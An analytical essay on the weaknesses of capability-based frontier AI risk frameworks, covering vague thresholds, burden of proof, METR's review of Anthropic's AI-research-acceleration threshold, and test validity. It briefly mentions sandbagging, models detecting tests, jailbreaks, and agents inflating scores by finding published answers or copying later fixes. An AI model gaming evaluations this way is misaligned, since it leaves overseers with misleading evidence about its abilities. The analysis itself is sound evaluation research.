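# Limitations of capability-based frameworks for assessing AI risk, and the research that would close their evidence gaps

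## What a capability-based risk assessment is

In a capability-based risk assessment, an AI developer or regulator judges how dangerous an AI model is by finding out what it can do. Developers use this method on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, to assess the risk of very large-scale harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that runs too fast for people to oversee. They decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test new models for them, and add protections if a model has or might have one.

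A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer believes a model needs stronger protection or work on it should stop. A typical threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means relative to the tools available in 2021. The *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes its thresholds and its planned response to each.

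A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a domain that matters for risk. Some evaluations are question sets that a computer can mark quickly, while others need human experts or volunteers and take much longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways in which the Forum's members, the large AI developers, draw findings from such tests. In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, and can stop there if the new model scores consistently lower. In a bottleneck assessment, it asks experts which skill a would-be attacker needs but lacks, such as laboratory technique, and tests whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, it has novices attempt a simulated version of the attack, some with the model and some without, and compares how often they succeed. The Forum presents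 these methods roughly in order of effort, and a developer moves to the next one if the previous one cannot show that the model is safe. In practice, developers often mix them.

A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from turning into harm. The change log for Anthropic's framework (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan that shows the range of safeguards. The plan has four layers against misuse: limits on who gets access, automatic filters on what users type and what the model answers, slower and more thorough monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round the filters. Separate controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft.

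### From threshold to action

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this sequence. Under the 2025 framework, a model is at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, using software tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. The framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

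On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts, it could not rule out this level for Astra. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it declared on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. One of these, new monitoring, added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 5 November, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical and gave only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

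So the threshold did trigger action, based on test results. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards the Critical level would need. The threshold required a stop, but OpenAI had not yet written the conditions for starting again.

### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

Two other kinds of line appear in AI policy, and people often run them together with capability thresholds.

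A training-compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses 10^26. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore crosses the European threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this before training begins, when there is no model to test.

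Compute tracks danger only loosely. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Anthropic ran into a related problem with its first framework, which called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that tests would give warning while a model was still well below the scale of a dangerous one. A year later, Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Both laws use compute mainly to determine which developers have duties, and the judgement about danger has to rest on other evidence.

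A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm. A hypothetical example is a rule that no model may add more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Risk is what ultimately matters, and a capability threshold is a stand-in for it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no figure for the probability of such a harm and asks only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

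### Where the frameworks came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) already contained much of the scheme. Its 21 contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a few non-profit groups. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. It recommends that developers evaluate weaker precursor models before a big training run, test at intervals during the run, and keep testing after release. It also recommends delaying or pausing the run if a result is worrying enough.

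Shevlane and colleagues asked whether each model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to, meaning that it tends to apply its abilities harmfully when left to act. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its own goals went wrong. A model was therefore classified by its capabilities first, and evidence about propensity came in afterwards, as part of the case for deploying a dangerous model anyway.

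The companies kept the capability assessment but made less use of propensity (what a model tends to do). OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has thresholds for three "Tracked Categories", all of them capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and undermining safeguards both involve propensity, and OpenAI put them among its "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical levels of their own.

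Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, the company replaced that text with a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and periodic reports on the risk from all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

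OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, three months after Anthropic's framework. The second version, of April 2025, loosened the rules in at least one respect. OpenAI had earlier said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework. Its risk levels were still in use in November, when GPT-6 Cyber received its rating.

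Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. The Frontier Model Forum also lists frameworks from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and finds that capability assessments serve much the same purpose in all of them. Developers still use capability thresholds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research.

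### Why developers chose capabilities

The most obvious reason to assess capabilities is that a developer can test them before any customer uses the model, and can repeat the tests during training. It can't observe in advance who will use the model, what they will attempt or how often they will succeed. OpenAI makes measurability a requirement, so a capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm.

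Developers can also specify a capability before any harm has occurred. An aviation regulator can start from a record of crashes, but there is no record of pandemics begun by a novice with an AI model's help, and the purpose of the assessment is to prevent the first one. Another of OpenAI's conditions, "net new", restricts the Tracked Categories to outcomes that could not have been brought about with pre-existing tools at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost. OpenAI notes in a footnote that developers may therefore need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

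There is a further argument, which seems to me the best of them only if one grants that the tests work.

If a model cannot do something dangerous even when a skilled person tries to make it, it hardly matters who gets access to it, whether its filters work or what it is inclined to do. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025, when it wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. The argument no longer applies once a model crosses a capability threshold, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards work.

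These advantages come with drawbacks. A danger that nobody knows how to measure tends not to get a threshold, however serious it is. OpenAI, for instance, keeps nuclear and radiological weapons among its Research Categories, which have no thresholds. A written threshold lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promise, but the company can rewrite the policy that contains it. Anthropic has issued at least nine versions of its policy in under three years.

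### The inference in six premises

A developer who judges risk from a test score has to rely on several claims that the score does not establish. The sections below examine these claims in turn. The example here is the novice threshold in biology.

1. **The threshold is clear about what counts as reaching it.** Competent assessors with the same evidence would agree on whether a model's help to a novice is "meaningful".
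2. **The tests measure that capability.** A high score on questions about laboratory work goes with real usefulness in a laboratory, and a low score means that the model lacks the ability.
3. **The capability gives real people uplift.** Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that is due to access to the model. A model may know the right answer and still fail to get a novice through the procedure.
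4. **The uplift makes the risk unacceptable.** Enough people would attempt an attack, and the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials and escaping detection, would stop too few of them.
5. **The dangerous routes pass through the threshold.** No model that stays below it leads to comparable harm in some other way.
6. **The finding holds until the next assessment.** Better tools, further training or new ways of using the model do not carry it over the line in the meantime.

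The argument can be weak even if each of these six premises looks reasonable alone. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are probably not independent. For example, vague wording in the threshold makes it harder both to choose a test and to say how much uplift would count.

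Developers also draw two different conclusions from the chain. The first is that a model over the threshold needs safeguards, which premises 1 to 4 support. The second is that a model under the threshold is safe to release without them. This also requires premises 5 and 6, and a converse of premises 3 and 4, namely that a model just below the threshold gives too little uplift to matter. A mistake about the first conclusion costs money and needlessly restricts legitimate users, while a mistake about the second leads to the release of a dangerous model, which nobody can recall if the developer has published the weights.

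## When a capability threshold counts as crossed

Premise 1, that a threshold is clear about what counts as reaching it, depends first on wording. OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry requires "meaningful" assistance to novices. Anthropic's current policy has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background, but it gives no figure for how much help is significant.

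Suppose that 5 of every 100 novices complete a simulated weapons task with the internet alone, and 15 do with a model's help. One assessor will point out that the model tripled the success rate, and another that 85 in 100 novices still failed. Both are right, and the word "significantly" doesn't settle which comparison to use or how large the difference has to be.

Some thresholds are more definite than others.

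| Threshold | What the text specifies | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Novices; a known threat; comparison with the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help"; "serious potential" for catastrophe; the baseline |
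| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs; harm at least comparable to COVID-19; comparison with, for example, the best AI models of 2023 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| Anthropic, sabotage by misaligned AI | The kind of harm: sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially likelier | "Highly relied on"; "extensive access"; "moderate capacity"; "plausible" |

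The detail of the threshold for novel weapons is in footnotes, most of which give examples that an assessor may depart from. The baselines also differ. A model that adds little compared with the chatbots of 2023 may still add a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, so the choice of baseline year can by itself decide whether the model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic's recommended safeguards also depend on an undefined term. The company says that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to "reliably" jailbreak the more dangerous models, but it doesn't say whether succeeding once in ten attempts counts as reliable.

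*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies across the industry define their thresholds loosely. The team, at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason and supporting quotations for each score. Some of the criteria concern risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition, numerical or verbal.

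Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The composite score was 75 percent for governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. A company can therefore get most of the way to better governance by copying its competitors, but it will find much less to copy if it wants a well-defined threshold.

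The percentages call for some caution because the scoring involved judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and one of them had helped write the ideal framework behind the criteria. They assessed companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Still, the finding about missing definitions is fairly easy to check, because a reader can look for a number in a policy.

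Vague wording also makes frameworks harder to enforce by law, because it is difficult to prove that a company ignored a threshold with no settled meaning. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic described the same difficulty when it announced its rewritten policy. It had hoped that thresholds would build agreement about risk. When a model reached one, Anthropic would add safeguards and then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, some models clearly came close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity".

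In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

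Vague wording is only part of the reason a model's status can remain unclear. If Anthropic had defined "significantly" as a doubling of novices' success rate, it would still have needed a measurement precise enough to distinguish a doubling from a 50% increase. Clearer wording would help define the threshold but wouldn't make the measurement more precise, so the two problems need different remedies.

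Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold matters less under Anthropic's new policy than it did under the old one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Under the recommended set, a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to catastrophe.

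Anthropic also no longer tries to name in advance the evaluations that will show a model has passed a threshold. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them, and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest safeguards alone. According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The old commitment was also less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not hold to similar commitments. The rewrite made an unclear finding less consequential, but most of the thresholds are still qualitative,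 so it is no easier to determine whether a model has crossed one.

### Shown, ruled out, or treated as crossed

A developer can report three things about a model near a threshold. Let *T* be the threshold, and suppose a test puts the model's ability between *L* and *U* with 95 percent confidence.

- If *L* is at or above *T*, the developer has shown that the model crossed the threshold.
- If *U* is below *T*, the developer has ruled out a crossing, at that level of confidence.
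- If *T* lies between *L* and *U*, the developer has done neither. It may still make a precautionary determination, which means that it treats the model as past the threshold because it cannot rule that out.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September it declared that the model had crossed that threshold.

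The statement "We found no evidence that the model has crossed" is true both of a model that passed thorough tests with a wide margin and of one that nobody tested, so it does not establish that a model is safe. The burden of proof therefore affects how hard a developer will try to test the model well. If a model counts as safe until someone shows a crossing, a weak test with a wide uncertainty interval works in the developer's favour. Treating the model as dangerous until someone rules out a crossing gives the developer a reason to run a better test, because a weak one would then cost it money.

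How probable a crossing must be before a developer should act depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose *C* is the loss from unnecessary safeguards, *M* is the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them, and *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold. Acting then has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *C*, the developer should act once *p* passes 10 percent. None of the threshold wordings above includes such a figure, so a company that "cannot rule out" a crossing might mean a probability of 5 percent or 60 percent.

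### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a useful test of premise 1 because it includes a number, which is unusual. Anthropic worries that AI systems that speed up AI research could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions.

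- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate must also be double the fastest one that it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

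Anthropic explains in a footnote that "double the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Because AI progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold (3 × 3). To double the rate, a company would have to achieve roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a single year.

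The footnote also says that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because it need not double the speed of progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed with this inference, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old. Even if he is right, progress could still be well short of twice as fast.

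In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its first risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument and published its assessment in May.

METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence did not establish it. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were framed unhelpfully. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

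METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic also gave it unpublished material, including some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Some of this evidence could not have existed when Anthropic released the model.

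In its next public report, in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was correct, but readers could not tell from it whether progress had barely sped up or had almost doubled in speed. After comparing the public report with the private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

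METR's own investigation was much more thorough than its review of the February report. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they had access to internal test scores and data on training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews. They published their results on 5 November. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

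The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, quotes METR's broader judgement, which also draws on the interviews and other internal evidence. METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

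METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the contributions simply add, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been roughly 1.2 times as fast as before. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff claimed to be about 12 times as productive.

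Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. METR was allowed to say that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its own policy.

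### One set of data, several answers

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the remaining scores show progress at about 1.4 times the earlier rate.

Some of Anthropic's own figures look more like a single jump in capability than a general speed-up. The company fitted a line through the index scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it.

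However, METR had data on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs finished between July and October. Zvi argues that the data on public models fit a single step at Mythos and no other change, but that the data on unreleased models do not. This doesn't refute Ord, whose figure of 1.4 already implies some continuing acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. He may well be right, but readers who have not seen the rest have to rely on METR's judgment.

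| Source of the figure | Speed of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | "Less than a factor of 2" |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate from test scores, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
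| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 (roughly 1.3 to 3) |
| Ord's reading of the test scores | About 1.4 |

These figures differ partly because the policy doesn't specify which models to count. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document because METR included newer, unreleased models. The ratio also depends on the comparison period. The threshold is a doubling of the *fastest* extended rate that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, and METR acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If growth was faster in an earlier period, the ratio under Anthropic's definition is below 1.9.

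Ord's adjustment removes the jump from a large training run, but on a literal reading that jump counts toward the first condition, which covers only how fast capabilities are improving. The cause of the jump matters under the second condition, which is whether automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. An assessor who leaves the jump out of the first condition will find the threshold clearly unmet, while one who includes it will find a ratio close to 2 and then has to decide about the cause.

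Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The test scores alone could not strictly prove this or rule it out, because their lower limit is 1.5, well below 2, and their upper limit is 2.8.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had to describe its risks to investors. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*. Reports conflict on what it then said about the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic stated in its latest filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models. Zinner dates that statement to 10 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*,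 relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company said it might soon reach the threshold with future models and had not identified any current model as past it.

These accounts may describe different amendments. They may also be compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. The company could meet the threshold through a forecast about unfinished models, even if none of its existing models had crossed it. Investors and regulators still need to know whether the safeguards are due now or when the next model arrives. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

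### Does acting early make up for a vague threshold?

A defender of capability thresholds can reply that none of this does much harm if developers act before they are sure a threshold has been crossed. On this view, the warning doesn't have to come at exactly the right moment, provided that it comes early enough and developers act on it.

The record in biology supports the reply. Anthropic activated its stronger protections for relevant models in May 2025 without waiting for proof, and later judged that the burden of doing so had been reasonable. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent. Both developers already had suitable safeguards, chiefly automatic filters, so applying them unnecessarily would have been a fairly small burden.

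Automated research is a harder case, partly because a developer must notice an acceleration early to act early. UA.News reports that Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately. The safeguards are also far more demanding. For a model past this threshold, Anthropic recommends protection that would probably amount to SL4, the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, along with measures to stop even the company's chief executive from misusing its models. It does not promise to meet the whole standard on its own. More demanding safeguards give a developer a stronger incentive to read an ambiguous result as "less than a factor of 2".

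Early action also does little to persuade others. A company that adds safeguards because it is unsure has no finding that would oblige a competitor or a government to do the same. Anthropic itself concluded that its internal uncertainty made a weak case for wider action. The warning-light view is therefore a fair defence of what one careful company does with its own models, as long as the safeguards are affordable, but it gives little support for basing binding industry-wide rules on thresholds.

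### What numbers and decision rules would fix

Most of the dispute over Anthropic's threshold concerns choices that the company could have written down beforehand. It could have named the comparison period and the index, required counting every model it had trained, released or not, and said how to treat a jump from an unusually large training run. Most importantly, it could have said who bears the burden of proof.

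Anthropic's policy could say that the threshold counts as crossed unless the upper end of the 95 percent interval is below 2. Under that rule, METR's November estimate would have counted as a crossing, because its upper end was 2.8. If the policy instead required the lower end to reach 2, the same estimate would not have counted. The policy contains neither rule, so people who accept the same measurement can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

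A rule based on probability would reach a similar result. If METR's interval is read loosely as a probability distribution around 1.9, with a longer upper tail, the true ratio has roughly a 40 percent chance of being 2 or more. That is far above the 10 percent at which action is justified if missing a danger is nine times as bad as adding needless safeguards. The rule also rightly makes the gap between 1.97 and 2 unimportant, since no one has argued that the danger begins at exactly 2.

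Setting numbers in advance does not solve every problem. The index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and METR warned that it could exaggerate real improvement. A precise threshold does not correct for that. Someone must also still judge how much of the acceleration AI has caused, because that depends on what would have happened without it. And Anthropic could still redact the supporting data or rewrite the rule.

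Tests chosen in advance may become uninformative as models improve. By 2026, Anthropic would have learned little from a biology test chosen in 2023, because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to commit to particular evaluations, but a much weaker reason to leave the burden of proof open. A company can promise to treat a model as dangerous until it has ruled out that the model has crossed the threshold, and set a date for publishing its decision, without saying which test it will use.

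## What a test result shows about a model's capability

Developers cannot ask a novice to build a real biological weapon with a model's help, so they give the model a safer task, such as written questions about laboratory work, and use the score to infer whether the model has the dangerous ability. Premise 2 is that this inference is sound for both high and low scores.

### Whether a test measures the right ability

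Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they can't observe intelligence or personality traits directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity for AI as how strongly a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) supports claims about the ability being tested.

A multiple-choice question about a cell culture that has died makes clear that something went wrong, describes the symptoms, and lists the right answer among a few wrong ones. In a laboratory, someone has to notice the problem, describe it accurately and carry out the remedy by hand. A model could therefore answer hundreds of such questions correctly and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. Conversely, a model that does badly on obscure facts might guide a beginner quite well through an ordinary procedure.

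Developers use multiple-choice questions anyway because a computer can score them in minutes. Open-ended answers give a much fuller picture of what a model can do, according to *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the UK government's AI Security Institute. But an open-ended answer is still only text. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biological risks, accuracy on written or computer-only tasks may not predict how a model performs across a whole laboratory procedure, and test designers often haven't established that it does.

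The review gives the example of WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers altered a language model so that it scored lower on WMDP but kept most of its general ability. The lower score doesn't show that the model has lost all the hazardous knowledge, or that nobody can restore it.

Weak validation is common across the field. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity. The sample consists of research published up to 2024, so developers' private tests for dangerous abilities may be better. But the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, concedes that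 "benchmark validity is often under-assessed".

One way to check a benchmark is to compare it with the work it stands for. METR (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real open-source software. A model passes a task if its repair passes automated checks. METR had four maintainers from three of the software projects review 296 AI-written repairs and 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human repairs, so METR adjusted the AI results for their strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the automated checks, and their approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

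Each model in METR's study had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer revises the work after a reviewer's comments, so METR does not claim that the models were half as good as their scores. Better prompting might have fixed many of the rejected repairs. The study therefore gives good evidence that the scores overstated how useful the models were under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about what they could do with help. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

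OpenAI found that automated checks also sometimes reject correct repairs, because programmers wrote the checks to verify one particular change rather than to define every acceptable solution. This affected only 1 of the 27 issues in METR's small sample.

Combining many benchmarks should partly cancel out the faults of individual tests, but it does not by itself show what abilities a model has. Psychologists use statistical methods to look for a few underlying abilities behind many scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that when researchers apply these methods to AI, the main "ability" they find is largely a proxy for the size of the model. Kearns's own method takes size into account when it estimates abilities and allows for measurement error in each score. It predicted results on benchmarks outside its sample better than a rival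 method that ignores measurement error. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, so it may not work as well for frontier models or dangerous abilities.

His finding still matters for how developers screen their models. The Forum recommends that relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one, use benchmarks that correlate strongly with general ability. This is sensible for a quick comparison, but a developer could train a model of ordinary general ability on a lot of specialised biology, and a benchmark that mostly tracks size would measure the effect of that training poorly. The Forum acknowledges this possibility and suggests that subject experts look for it.

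### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task under those conditions. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of ability, a bad prompt, a missing tool or too little time.

Elicitation is the work testers do to remove such obstacles. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as writing prompts that break a task into steps, giving the model access to the internet or a programming environment, and generating many answers and keeping the best. Testers can also put the model inside a "scaffold", software that lets it act, see the result and try again. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would have.

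In Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold a year. At that pace, a 5-fold increase takes about nine months and a 20-fold increase about sixteen. A developer that skips elicitation could therefore mistake a new model for one roughly a year older. The conversion is rough because the gains from elicitation differ greatly between tasks.

Some failures have more ordinary causes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, step-by-step records of what AI agents did during tests, and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports. They found that some results overstated the agents' capability and others understated it.

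| Problem | Effect on the score | Example from the logs and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Too low | Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some tests |
| Scoring faults | Too low | A bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent on one suite |
| Refusals | Too low | The model declined the task, and the test counted this as inability |
| Published answers | Too high | Agents found solutions to cybersecurity puzzles in online blogs |
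| Shortcuts | Too high | Agents copied a repair from a later version of the software |

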